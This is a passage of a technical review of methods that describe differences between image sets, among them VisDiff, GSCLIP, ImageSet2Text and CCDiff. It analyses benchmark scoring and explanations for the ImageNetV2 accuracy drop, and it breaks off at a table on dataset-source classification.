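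The choice of ranker makes a larger difference. With the same proposer, CLIP scores 0.61 on the hard pairs, LLaVA-1.5 scores 0.38 and Vicuna-1.5 scores 0.31. Without any ranker, GPT-4's own order scores 0.54, so both question-answering rankers make the order worse. This may be because a model that answers "yes" too readily often does so for the correct description in both sets, which lets a worse candidate rank above it. On the ImageNet pairs, however, LLaVA-1.5 ties with CLIP at 0.78. Those pairs mostly involve a conspicuous style or setting, which makes the yes/no questions easier to answer.

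### Labels that do not fit the definition

The judge checks whether a description agrees with a search query, not whether the description is true more often of images in A than in B. The two tests usually, but not always, give the same result.

One hard pair contrasts "Acoustic guitars being played" with "Classical guitars being played". Classical guitars are acoustic, so "acoustic guitars" is true of both sets and has a gap of about zero. The judge should still give it full credit because it matches the label. The same applies to "Books with hardcover binding" against "Books with leather-bound covers", since most leather-bound books have hard covers. For the guitar pair, a more accurate description, such as "steel-string guitars", would probably get half credit because it is narrower than the label.

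Other pairs contrast things that are hardly visible. The hard group includes Merlot and Cabernet Sauvignon in a glass, orchestras playing Baroque and Classical music, and poems in free verse and in sonnet form. For the poems, VisDiff's top description was "free verse poetry", which had an AUROC of 0.85 and received full credit. The layout may have helped, since a sonnet has a recognisable shape on the page. But some pictures returned by a search for free verse probably have the words "free verse" printed on them, and CLIP responds to text in images. A wine bottle next to the glass may also carry the name of the grape. In such cases the answer is true of the images, but the score may reflect reading text rather than detecting a visual difference.

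The judge also ignores true differences other than the labeled one. Suppose that in the benchmark's horse pair, most of the races are on grass and most of the dressage is in sand arenas. "Horses on grass" would then be a true difference, but it doesn't match the label, "People riding racing horses", and could earn nothing. An auditor usually wants to know about several differences, especially unexpected ones. Acc@5 gives no credit for finding more than one, because it keeps only the best score. Five paraphrases of the label score the same as one correct description and four false ones.

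Users can't tell from the AUROC which descriptions are correct either. Dunlap and colleagues print six examples where VisDiff succeeded and six where it failed. The top descriptions have AUROCs from 0.85 to 1.00 in the successful cases and from 0.69 to 0.99 in the failures. When VisDiff compared motorcycles with bicycles, "futuristic motorcycle design" had an AUROC of 0.99 but earned only half credit. In another comparison, "free verse poetry" earned full credit with 0.85. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

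### Missing kinds of difference

Most of the labels concern objects, styles and actions. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that differences in position, size and image quality are missing. One reason is the reliance on search to collect images. A search for "a cat to the left of a dog" often returns pictures with the cat on the right, so it cannot supply a clean set.

As a result, VisDiffBench omits the left-right differences on which CLIP does no better than guessing. The score of 0.61 therefore probably overstates how well VisDiff would do on a set of subtle differences with many of this kind. Image quality also matters in audits, because two datasets may come from different cameras. The ImageNet* pairs include fog and studio lighting, but none concerns noise or resolution.

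*VDiff-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for single image pairs, includes low-level changes as well as changes in objects and text. It needs no LLM judge because the model chooses among several descriptions that people have verified. A similar multiple-choice test would be possible for image sets and would remove the uncertainty about half credit. But it would only test whether a system recognises the right description, whereas VisDiff has to generate it.

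### Mixed sets

In most audits, no description will be true of every image in A and none in B. Dunlap and colleagues simulate this by randomly swapping images between the two sets of each hard pair. They report the degree of mixing as purity, P = 1 − 2s, where s is the share of each set that is swapped. Purity is 100% with no swaps and 0% when half of each set is swapped. At 40% purity, s is 0.30, so each set contains 70% of its original images and 30% from the other set.

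VisDiff's Acc@1 on the hard pairs falls from 63% at full purity to 49% at 40% purity. The researchers call this robust, and the 14-point drop is modest, partly because of how AUROC responds to swapping images between the sets.

Suppose a description has an AUROC of θ on the original sets, and draw one image from each mixed set. With probability (1 − s)², neither image has changed sets, and the one from A wins with probability θ. With probability s², both have, and the one now in A wins with probability 1 − θ. In the remaining cases both images come from the same original set, so each wins half the time. Adding these gives

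AUROC after swapping = (1 − s)²θ + s²(1 − θ) + s(1 − s) = ½ + P(θ − ½).

Swapping therefore shrinks the distance between each candidate's AUROC and 0.5 by the same factor. At 40% purity, an AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.66 and one of 0.80 falls to 0.62, but their order stays the same apart from chance. With 100 images per set, chance can change the order of candidates with close scores. It can also make a correct but weak description fail the significance test. For example, an AUROC of 0.69 would fall to about 0.58, close to the borderline for a test at the 0.05 level.

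The proposer has the harder task. On average, a sample of 20 images from A now contains 14 from the original A and 6 from the original B, and a sample from B has the reverse. GPT-4 has to detect this difference in proportions from the captions alone. Much of the drop in accuracy probably comes from this stage, though Dunlap and colleagues do not report the proposer's accuracy separately.

The test also covers only one kind of impurity. If a description was true of all the original A images and none of the original B images, the gap p_A − p_B after swapping equals P. A purity of 40% still leaves a gap of 40 percentage points, compared with 5 points for the wheelchair users, who appeared in 5% of A and none of B. Swapping cannot make such a feature rare in A and absent from B, because every image that leaves A goes into B. For their driving benchmark, Truetsch and colleagues therefore dilute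 both sets with images from a third set, chosen to resemble the other two.

### Fully shuffled sets

At 0% purity, VisDiff's accuracy is close to zero, but false descriptions would also score zero, so this does not show that VisDiff gives no description. Dunlap and colleagues' shuffling also makes a low score almost inevitable. If exactly half of each set is swapped, both sets end up with 50 images from the original A and 50 from the original B. A description that fits all the A images and none of the B images is then true of exactly half of each set, so its gap is zero. Other traits are not balanced in this way. By chance, one shuffled set may contain more close-ups or night pictures, and a description of that imbalance could pass the test. The shuffling therefore protects best against a description of the original difference, which is the only false description that would raise the score.

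Truetsch and colleagues found that a system can score well even on shuffled sets. They gave a vision-language model 100 images from each set and had it propose and rank differences in one step. On driving images at 0% purity, where both kinds of image were equally common in each set, it still named the original difference in 35% of cases. They suggest that the model recognised the two kinds within the mixture and reported the contrast between them. This would be a false positive in real use, as they point out, so higher accuracy is worse at 0% purity, unlike at every other level.

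A direct test would use pairs without a difference and count every description the system returns. *DiffSpot* (2026), a benchmark of paired screenshots of web pages, includes 500 unchanged pairs for this purpose. For image sets, one could split a single large set at random, run VisDiff on the two halves and count the candidates that pass its filter. With a test at the 0.05 level, one would expect about 1.5 of 30 candidates to pass by chance. The count would show whether more pass than that, which could happen because VisDiff proposes and tests candidates on some of the same images.

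## Three other methods: GSCLIP, ImageSet2Text and CCDiff

VisDiff can only find differences that GPT-4 proposes, and it gives GPT-4 captions for at most 120 images. Three other methods get candidate differences in other ways. GSCLIP generates them before processing any images, ImageSet2Text describes each set separately, and CCDiff selects from a shared pool of concepts.

### Candidates written in advance

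*GSCLIP* (Zhu, Liang and Zou, 2022), the oldest of these systems, assumes that both sets show the same main object, such as cats, and that the user knows what it is. Its first generator fills templates such as "a photo of a cat with …" with labels that come with the dataset. The second gives the language model GPT-2 the start of a sentence, such as "a photo of a cat that", and keeps every completion above a certain probability. Neither generator uses the images, so every comparison of cat pictures starts from the same list of candidate descriptions, whether the sets differ in the furniture or in the colour of the fur. Dunlap and colleagues call this list a pre-defined text bank and object that the resulting descriptions are not very descriptive.

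To choose from the list, GSCLIP pairs each candidate with its negation, for example "a photo of a cat with grass" and "a photo of a cat without grass". It encodes both sentences with CLIP and subtracts one vector from the other to get a direction d. For each image vector e, it computes |e · d|. It then compares these values between the two sets with a t-test and ranks the candidates by p-value, smallest first.

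Since CLIP gives a sentence and its negation almost the same vector, d will usually be short. Its length doesn't affect the t-test, because multiplying d by ten just multiplies every value by ten. Only the direction of d matters, and the negation may not be needed to find it. Zhu and colleagues got comparable results when they replaced the negated sentence with "a photo of a cat".

Taking the absolute value can also reverse the order of two images. If e · d is −0.03 for one image and −0.01 for another, the first has less of the trait but gets the higher value. A small p-value is therefore evidence that grass separates the sets, but not reliable evidence of which set has more of it.

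### The MetaShift test

Zhu and colleagues tested GSCLIP on MetaShift, a collection of 12,868 sets of natural photographs in 410 classes. Each set has a label for what appears with the main object, such as grass in a set of cat photographs. Truetsch and colleagues single out MetaShift among datasets of this type because it has explicit labels and enough sets for a meaningful evaluation, but Dunlap and colleagues found significant noise in it. In a second version, MetaShift-Attributes, the labels describe properties of the object itself.

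The test used 100 random pairs of sets from each version, and both sets in a pair had the same main object. An answer counted as correct if it contained the label of either set. The table gives the results with template candidates only, next to the accuracy expected from ordering the candidates randomly if two of them were correct.

| Test | Candidates (mean) | Correct in top 1 | Correct in top 3 | Correct in top 5 |
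|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift, GSCLIP | 66 | 30% | 50% | 63% |
| MetaShift, random order | 66 | 3% | 9% | 15% |
| MetaShift-Attributes, GSCLIP | 14 | 34% | 57% | 71% |
| MetaShift-Attributes, random order | 14 | 14% | 40% | 60% |

GSCLIP does far better than chance on MetaShift, where its top-five score is 63%. It does only somewhat better than chance on the attributes, where its top-five score is 71% but a random order would reach about 60%.

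The researchers then added up to 3,700 GPT-2 sentences per object. On MetaShift, the correct label still came first in 28% of cases, a good result for a list more than fifty times as long, but the top-five score fell from 63% to 46%. Zhu and colleagues take the drop as evidence that GPT-2's sentences are better than the templates, because they rank higher. However, a false sentence can also outrank a true one. When the researchers also accepted synonyms, the correct answer came first in 39% of MetaShift cases, so some of the sentences that outranked the labels meant the same thing. Synonyms explain less of the drop for the attributes, where first-place accuracy fell from 34% to 20% and recovered only to 25% when synonyms were accepted.

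With 3,700 candidates, about 185 would pass the t-test at the 0.05 level even if both sets came from the same source. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, though the p-values can still be used to rank the candidates.

### What a fixed vocabulary gains and loses

GSCLIP scores every candidate in a fixed list on every image, so unlike VisDiff's proposer, it cannot miss a trait because the trait was absent from a sample of 20 images. It also needs to encode the texts only once, and it returns the same answer each time. However, it cannot name anything missing from the list, and each addition to the list is another candidate that could outrank the correct one.

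Flora and colleagues measured both effects on their pairs with rare differences. Given a list of 20,000 common English words, GSCLIP ranked the exact label first in 2.78% of cases (5 of 180, if each of the 90 pairs counts once in each direction) and in the top five in 12.2%. Their own method, LatentDiff, reached 7.78% and 23.9%.

When scored by similarity of meaning, though, GSCLIP got 0.47 on these pairs and VisDiff got 0.298. So GSCLIP, an older method that uses a plain word list, did considerably better on rare differences. Part of the gap may arise because the known answers are object names such as "surfboard", which a single word can match more closely than a phrase can. But the result also fits the weakness of random sampling, since GSCLIP doesn't sample.

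LatentDiff also has a fixed vocabulary. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each CLIP vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. LatentDiff names each feature with the closest words from the 20,000-word list and looks for the features whose activity differs most between the sets. The names can be slightly wrong. When Flora and colleagues removed buildings from one half of ImageNet, the method returned "builder", and when they removed protective coverings, it returned "armor".

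To cover what the dictionary lacks, they added free-form proposals, which GPT-5-mini writes from captions of the most characteristic images. The average similarity to the known answer was 0.548 with five dictionary candidates, 0.615 with five free-form candidates, and 0.678 with three from the dictionary and two free-form. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.468 for the free-form method on the same pairs and does not explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear which source is better alone. Every mixture scored higher than either source alone, which suggests that each source finds some differences the other misses.

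### Describing one set at a time

ImageSet2Text avoids both a fixed list and a direct comparison. Riccio and colleagues have it build each description from triplets of a subject, an attribute and a value. It starts with the subject "image" and the attributes content, background and style. In each round it does the following:

1. It draws 10 random images. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes a question about one attribute, for example which colours are visible in the desert landscape.
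2. GPT-4o-mini answers the question for each image and condenses the ten answers into one triplet, such as desert, colour, gold. It also suggests attributes to ask about later, such as shade and brightness.
3. The system generalises the value by up to two steps in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. "Gold" becomes "yellow" and then "chromatic colour".
4. It tests these versions on the whole set, from the most general to the most specific, and keeps the most specific one that at least 80% of the images support.

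The test in the last step uses the same OpenCLIP model as VisDiff's ranker, but differently. To test "yellow", the system collects supporting phrases, containing "yellow" itself or narrower terms such as "gold" and "gamboge", and contradicting phrases, containing other colours such as "red" and "orange". Each image counts as a vote for the phrase with which it has the highest cosine similarity. The system needs no threshold on the similarity itself because it only checks whether an image is closer to a yellow desert than to a red one.

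The vote depends on how WordNet arranges its words. Riccio and colleagues found that in 1.49% of cases the contradicting terms were not real alternatives. WordNet lists "pachyderm" beside "proboscidean", for instance, although an elephant is both. In about another 2% of cases, the terms named things that look too similar for CLIP to tell apart, such as peaches and nectarines. The number of terms may also matter. If a word has twenty narrower terms and only two alternatives, an image that resembles none of them closely is more likely to match a supporting phrase.

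The number of questions does not depend on the size of the set. The system needs 10 to 30 rounds, so it asks roughly 100 to 300 questions about individual images. Encoding all the images takes longer. At the 12 images per second that Riccio and colleagues report for one graphics card, a million images would take about 23 hours. After that, each vote takes less than a tenth of a second.

### The 80% rule

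A summary should describe what most of the images have in common, and the 80% rule enforces this. A feature that appears in the ten sampled images by chance will fail the vote, and the system then falls back on a more general term. If half the deserts are gold and half are red, "gold" and "yellow" both fail, while "chromatic colour" can pass. The resulting description is true but nearly uninformative, since it fits almost any colour photograph.

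The rule works less well for comparing sets. It would miss a large difference if a trait appeared in 79% of the target set and none of the reference set, because neither description would mention it. A trait found in 81% of one set and 79% of the other would look like a difference, because only one description would include it. If wheelchair users appeared in 5% of a set of street photographs, that trait could not pass the vote, and it would probably never reach it, because the language model reduces ten answers to a single value.

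Riccio and colleagues consulted staff of Fundación ONCE, a Spanish accessibility organisation, about image descriptions for blind users. They report that the staff observed that the method works best for homogeneous sets. The researchers concluded that it should learn to detect distinct groups within a set.

### Descriptions in place of captions

Riccio and colleagues nevertheless used ImageSet2Text for set difference captioning, to test how complete its descriptions are. They ran it separately on the two sets in each of VisDiffBench's 150 PairedImageSets pairs. They then gave VisDiff's proposer the two lists of triplets instead of the BLIP-2 captions and left the ranker unchanged. The proposer wrote 15 candidates in each of two rounds, because it started producing irrelevant ones when asked for 30 at once.

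| Input to the proposer | Easy, Acc@1 | Medium, Acc@1 | Hard, Acc@1 | Hard, Acc@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 captions (VisDiff) | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| ImageSet2Text triplets | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The triplets do a little better at every level. The largest gain is 0.05 on the hard pairs, or 2.5 points out of 50, and it shrinks to 0.03 when compared with VisDiff's average of 0.63 over repeated runs. The results on six failures that Dunlap and colleagues had published are more persuasive. The triplets led to better answers in five of them, which Riccio and colleagues attribute to questions about details the captions omit. Some of the improvement may come from GPT-4o-mini, which is newer than BLIP-2. Testing VisDiff with captions written by GPT-4o-mini would have separated the two explanations.

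The 80% rule also suits the benchmark, whose labels should fit nearly all the images in the target set, so a correct description will usually pass the vote. The triplets would probably do worse than captions on a trait that few images show, because captions have some chance of including it.

An ablation compared four versions of the system on 15 pairs. Acc@1 was 0.67 without WordNet and 0.77 with it. Storing triplets instead of a running text raised it to 0.90, and adding a grammatical parser lowered it to 0.67 again. The rise from 0.77 to 0.90 is a difference of only two correct answers. The chosen version averages about 0.78 on all 150 pairs, so the 15-pair result probably overstates its accuracy.

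### The user study

To judge the descriptions more directly, Riccio and colleagues recruited 233 people online, of whom 198 completed the study. Each participant rated seven descriptions, six by ImageSet2Text and one control, on a scale from 1 to 5. They saw each description next to 16 images from the set.

| Quality | ImageSet2Text | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Accuracy | 3.76 | 1.43 |
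| Detail | 4.06 | 2.96 |
| Flow | 3.96 | 2.07 |

The controls were deliberately bad. One described penguins for an unrelated set of pictures, and another consisted of fragments such as "Dogs. Playing. In a park." Riccio and colleagues state that the controls are not a baseline, so the comparison mainly shows that participants noticed obvious faults. Accuracy, the most important of the four qualities in an audit, got the lowest score. The accuracy rating is also incomplete, because someone who sees 16 of 100 images can't judge whether the description fits the other 84.

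The 2025 preprint also includes a stricter test of accuracy. The researchers collected 116 groups of web images that share a caption, shortened each ImageSet2Text description to one sentence and had a language model judge whether it was equivalent to the shared caption. The model judged them equivalent for 34.5% of the groups, the best result of any method tested. GPT-4V scored 30.2% from one random image per group, so examining the whole set added only a little here. On 105 groups of paintings that share a style and genre, and in some cases an artist, ImageSet2Text scored 24.8%, compared with 20.8% for GPT-4V with its best grid of images.

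### Directions that two sets do not share

*CCDiff*, a 2026 conference paper by Bisht, Li and colleagues, again chooses from a pool of concepts, but with a different statistical tool, canonical correlation analysis. This method normally finds what two groups of measurements have in common. Given students' marks in several science subjects and several languages, for example, it finds a weighted sum of the science marks and a weighted sum of the language marks that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. *Unsupervised Correlation Analysis* describes this as the classical way to connect two domains, such as images and their text descriptions.

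Two image sets have no such pairing, since no racing picture belongs to a particular dressage picture. One can instead represent each set by the directions along which its image vectors vary and compare those directions. As *Discriminative extended canonical correlation analysis for pattern set matching* (2013) explains, the canonical vectors then give the most similar modes of variation in the two sets, and the correlations measure how well they match. Formally, the first correlation is the largest value of

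u · v,

where u and v are vectors of length 1, u is a combination of A's directions and v a combination of B's. Each further pair must be at right angles to the earlier ones.

In a simplified example, image vectors have only three coordinates, for grass, people and snow. The pictures in A vary in grass and people, and those in B vary in people and snow. The people direction, which both sets contain, is the best match, with a correlation of 1. The remaining directions, grass in A and snow in B, have a correlation of 0. Ordinary canonical correlation analysis is used to find the first pair. CCDiff uses an inverse form to find the pairs with low correlations, because those directions correspond to differences between the sets.

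The 2013 paper recommends canonical correlation because it ignores variation found in only one set, which may come from different recording conditions or corrupted images. The inversion loses this strength, because a search for low correlations will pick up that variation. Learning that recording conditions differ may help an auditor, but finding a few corrupted files will not.

CCDiff therefore ranks concepts by a score that balances low correlation against how representative a concept is of its own set. Before the correlation analysis, it builds a shared pool of candidates from a domain vocabulary or a lightweight captioning model, then filters the pool separately for each set. The score should lower the rank of "rodeo" in the horse example. If representativeness depends on how many images fit a concept, the score will also lower the rank of rare but important traits, as AUROC does.

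Bisht and colleagues report that CCDiff runs more than twice as fast as existing approaches and uses no language-model tokens for the core search. It also needs no training. VisDiff sends GPT-4 only three requests per comparison, so the token savings are modest for a single comparison but would add up over thousands.

They tested the method on VisDiffBench, MetaShift and MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays, and concluded that it matches or exceeds earlier methods based on language models. Their abstract gives no accuracy figures, so any improvement could be too small to matter.

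## ImageNet and ImageNetV2: explaining a drop in accuracy

The pairs in VisDiffBench have known answers, but an audit usually starts from an unanswered question, such as why models are less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. The most widely used version of ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For over a decade, researchers have measured progress in image classification by the share of its 50,000 validation images that a model labels correctly. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the collection process to produce a new test set, ImageNetV2. Models should have done about equally well on both, but most lost 11 to 14 percentage points on the new one, and the best model fell from 83% to 72%.

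Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. If the drop had instead come from researchers tuning their models to the old validation images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had the most tuning behind them. They lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could not tell what made the new images harder, but they suggested object size, photo filters and unusual poses as candidates, and asked whether the difference could be described succinctly.

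### The collection process

The new images came from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied nearly all the original validation images. Recht and colleagues searched a later period, from July 2012 to July 2013, because ImageNet might have used up the good photographs from its own period. For classes with too few suitable images, they extended the search to July 2014.

Crowdworkers then saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. At least ten workers judged each image, and the grids included some original validation images for comparison. For each class, the researchers sorted the original images into five bands by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. Finally, they checked every image by hand and replaced unsuitable ones, including some that were blurry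 or "overly edited".

### "Photos taken from Instagram"

Dunlap and colleagues ran VisDiff with ImageNetV2 as the target set and ImageNet as the reference set. The top description was "photos taken from Instagram". They conjecture that this reflects the later dates of ImageNetV2's images and may help explain the drop in accuracy. Instagram grew from 50 million users in 2012 to 300 million in 2014, so a small shift in dates could have added many more photos in that style.

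The description can't be literally true of the images' source, which was Flickr. CLIP may have responded to anything that often accompanies the word "Instagram" on the web, such as colour filters, square frames or groups of friends, and these could affect a classifier in different ways. The top rank also doesn't show that the difference is large, and the paper gives no AUROC for it. With 10,000 images in one set and 50,000 in the other, even an AUROC of 0.51 would be statistically significant. If the detector were perfect, that would mean the feature was only two percentage points more common in one set than in the other.

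As further evidence, Dunlap and colleagues examined the upload dates in ImageNetV2's metadata and report that 72% of the images date from 2012 to 2013 and 28% from 2013 to 2014. This confirms that the images are recent, but Recht and colleagues had chosen those years, so the check provides no evidence about Instagram. The split is also uncertain, because the metadata give a minimum and a maximum upload date for each image, although a photograph on Flickr has only one. The two dates may be the limits of the search that found the image, in which case some of the 28% could be older.

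The paper dates the original ImageNet images to before 2012 in the main text but to 2010 or earlier in the appendix. The discrepancy matters because Instagram launched in October 2010. If the appendix is right, ImageNet can contain almost no Instagram photographs, whereas the date in the main text would allow more than a year of them.

A 2019 result is evidence that the images' dates were not the main cause of the drop. Recht and colleagues built two other test sets from the same pool of Flickr images, changing only how they used the selection frequencies. The original validation images had a mean selection frequency of 0.71.

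| Images chosen for each class | Mean selection frequency | Mean change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten that match the original distribution (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Ten with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets come from the later period, yet models did better on the last one than on the original images. Later dates alone therefore can't explain a drop of 12 points. They could still contribute, because the last set's images are much clearer than the originals, and accuracy on it might have been even higher with older photographs. Instagram-style images might also be rarer among the images workers selected most often. One could check this by running VisDiff on ImageNetV2 and the last set, which were drawn from the same period but differ in accuracy by 14 points.

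### Ten images per class

Dunlap and colleagues also ran VisDiff separately on each of the 1,000 classes. They print five of the results with the highest scores:

| Class | What VisDiff found more often in ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|
| Hand-held computer | Twitter, WhatsApp and similar apps |
| Palace | Buildings in East Asian styles |
| Pier | Water at night |
| Dining table | People who pose for the camera |
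| Wig | Dolls seen from close up |

For the class "horizontal bar", a piece of gymnastics equipment, the descriptions included "men's gymnastics events" and "London 2012 Olympics". The researchers looked at the images and found photographs of the men's high bar event at those Games.

The Olympic result has the best support. Recht and colleagues had already noticed that sorting their search results by upload date produced many similar pictures of the 2012 Games for this class. They removed near-duplicates, but other photographs of the event evidently remained. VisDiff thus detected a real feature of the collection process without any information about that process. The result for hand-held computers also fits the later dates, since phones and their apps were changing quickly.

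The other results are harder to explain by date, since there is no obvious reason why photographs from 2012 to 2014 should show more East Asian palaces or more piers at night. But each class in ImageNetV2 has only ten images, so one image changes a trait's share by ten percentage points. Another description for the palace class mentions the Forbidden City in Beijing, and three photographs from one visitor's trip would make that look like a large difference.

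With only ten target images, the ranker can't provide an independent check, because the proposer's usual sample of 20 is large enough to include them all.

Chance differences are also large with sets this small. Suppose the reference set for a class is its 50 validation images, and both sets come from the same source. The AUROC of a description fixed in advance would have a standard deviation of about 0.10. With one such description per class, the highest of the 1,000 AUROCs would be around 0.8 by chance alone, and VisDiff tests up to 30 per class. The printed results are those with the highest AUROCs, so some may be due to chance.

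This matters only for claims that go beyond these ten images, such as claims about Flickr photographs of that period. Recht and colleagues collected 208,145 candidates, or about 208 per class, so one could test each description on the candidates that workers accepted but that are not in ImageNetV2.

Dunlap and colleagues see several of the class results as examples of Instagram-style photography. But with 1,000 classes to choose from, one can find a few examples to fit almost any theme. A fairer test would also run VisDiff with the sets swapped and mix the two lists of descriptions. People would then mark the descriptions that sound like Instagram, without knowing which list each came from.

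The class results also explain very little of the drop by themselves. Each class makes up 0.1% of the test set, so even if a model got every original image in the five listed classes right and every new one wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point.

### Noise in the selection frequencies

Three years before VisDiff, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) offered a rival explanation in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. They argue that the step meant to make the two sets equally difficult made ImageNetV2 harder.

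They illustrate the problem with coins. One pile contains trick coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks the fair coins that landed heads each time, because their record matches that of the trick coins. But if the person flips the chosen coins again, only about half will land heads.

The same thing happens with images. Suppose that workers select a clear image 90% of the time and a doubtful one 60% of the time, and that 80% of ImageNet's images are clear but only 20% of the Flickr candidates are. If eight out of ten workers select an image, Bayes' rule gives an 86% chance that it is clear if it came from ImageNet, but only 29% if it came from Flickr. The expected true selection frequencies of two such images are about 86% and 69%, although both have an observed frequency of 80%. Matching on observed frequency therefore selects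 new images that are, on average, less clear than the originals.

Engstrom and colleagues derive the size of the effect in a simple model, where the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution for Flickr and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution for ImageNet. With n workers per image, the matched set has the distribution

n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_Flickr.

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the result is 71% ImageNet and 29% unfiltered Flickr. The Flickr share approaches zero only as the number of workers grows without limit.

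Engstrom and colleagues tested this explanation by having 40 new workers judge each image. The mean selection frequency was 85.2% for the ImageNet images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. The new workers were screened and better paid, which may explain why both figures rose, but probably not why the order reversed, since the workers did not know which set an image came from. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching on the original data with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect from noisier measurements.

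They then estimated how accurate the models would be if ImageNetV2 had the same selection frequencies as ImageNet. When they used the new measurements directly, the average drop fell from 11.7 to 5.7 points. This correction is too small, because frequencies estimated from 40 judgements are still noisy. The jackknife, a standard method for removing such bias, gave a drop of 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true frequencies gave 3.6, with an uncertainty of 1.5. The share of the drop that selection frequency accounts for depends on the method, from about half with the simplest correction to 8.1 of the 11.7 points with the statistical model.

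Dunlap and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that the two sets differ, but say the reasons for the drop are unclear. The two explanations are compatible, because selection frequency isn't a visual property. Workers may reject an image because the object is small or because a filter obscures it. The style of Instagram-like images could account for part of the 8.1 points only if those images have low selection frequencies. Otherwise, it can help explain only the rest of the drop.

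### Images with more than one correct label

More recent work suggests that the labels contribute to the drop. ImageNet gives each image one label, so a model that names another object in the picture gets no credit. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, found that about 48% of ImageNetV2 images have several valid labels, compared with about 16% of the original validation images. The 315 models they tested lost between 6 and 14 points under the usual scoring. When any valid label counted as correct, the models lost between 0 and 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one point.

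These figures may overstate the effect, because the additional labels for the two sets came from different projects. If ImageNetV2's annotators accepted labels more readily, this would raise both the share of images with several labels and the accuracy under the new scoring. An earlier check of 1,000 images from each set found a much smaller difference, 34.4% against 30.0%. Anzaku and colleagues also report that some of the drop remains when they compare images with the same number of labels.

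This explanation might overlap with VisDiff's findings too. A photograph of people posing at a dining table may also show a plate and a wine bottle, which are both ImageNet classes. If models fail on such images because those objects are unlabeled, the remedy is to correct the labels rather than train on more such photographs. The distinction still matters in current research. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses ImageNetV2 to test how well models handle a natural shift in the data, but a drop caused by missing labels would be weak evidence of that.

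### From a difference to a cause

Accuracy can fall even when the difference between two image sets is hard to detect. Recht and colleagues also made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They trained networks to tell the old images from the new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. Yet a standard classifier of the same type was about eight percentage points less accurate on the new set. The networks were trained on only 3,200 images, so a larger sample might have revealed a difference.

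Conversely, a real difference may have little effect on accuracy. Let p_A and p_B be the shares of ImageNetV2 and ImageNet images that have some trait. Suppose a model is right on a share r of images with the trait and a share q of images without it, and that r and q are the same in both sets. The trait then causes a drop of

(p_A − p_B)(q − r).

If 30% of ImageNetV2 and 10% of ImageNet were Instagram-style, and the model were 15 points less accurate on such images, this difference would account for 3 points of the drop. For it to account for all 11.7 points, the model would have to be 58.5 points less accurate on them. If the shares differed by only two percentage points, the difference could explain at most two points of the drop.

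Measuring these quantities would directly test the Instagram hypothesis. People who don't know which set an image comes from would mark the Instagram-style images in samples of both, based on visible features such as filters and borders. One could then compare a model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 images with and without that style. The comparison should be within classes, because dining tables may be both more common on Instagram and harder to recognise than sharks.

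The next step would be to reweight ImageNetV2 so that the trait is as common as in ImageNet, and to see how much of the drop disappears. Engstrom and colleagues did this for selection frequency, and the calculation would have the same weakness here, because errors in marking the trait would leave part of its effect uncorrected.

Even a successful correction would not prove that the style itself causes the errors, since Instagram-style photographs may also contain smaller objects or more people. An experiment could settle this for filters and borders by adding them to the original ImageNet images, leaving everything else unchanged, and measuring how much accuracy falls.

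## YFCC, CC and DataComp: how much of a difference words can carry

VisDiff can only report differences that have been put into words. One way to measure how much this misses is to take image sets that a neural network easily tells apart, replace every image with a caption, and test how well a network can still tell the sets apart. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) did this in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* with three collections that researchers use to train general-purpose vision models. YFCC consists of 100 million images from Flickr, CC of 12 million image-text pairs from the internet, and DataComp of a billion pairs from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

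### Guessing where an image came from

The experiment dates to 2011, when Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to predict which dataset an image came from. They reasoned that this should be difficult if datasets were unbiased samples of the visual world. "Bias" here means uneven coverage of the world rather than social prejudice.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment with modern networks. After training on a million images each from YFCC, CC and DataComp, a network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. As a control, they trained a network to tell apart three random sets drawn from YFCC alone. It did no better than chance on new images, so the 84.7% must come from real differences between the datasets.

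People do much worse than the network at this task. Twenty researchers, who could browse labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%, a gain over chance about a quarter of the network's. They mentioned white backgrounds and single items as signs of DataComp, and people and scenery as signs of YFCC. A tiny network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

### Removing part of every image

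To find out what information the network uses, Zeng and colleagues transformed every image so that only one kind of information remained, trained a new network on the transformed images, and tested it on new images transformed in the same way. Retraining is essential because a network trained on photographs would probably fail on line drawings, which look different from its training images, even if the drawings contained all the necessary information.

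They trained for less time than Liu and He, so their network reached 82.0% on the original images. The table's last column gives each network's gain over chance as a share of the gain on the original images.

| What the network receives | Accuracy | Share of the gain over chance |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% | 100% |
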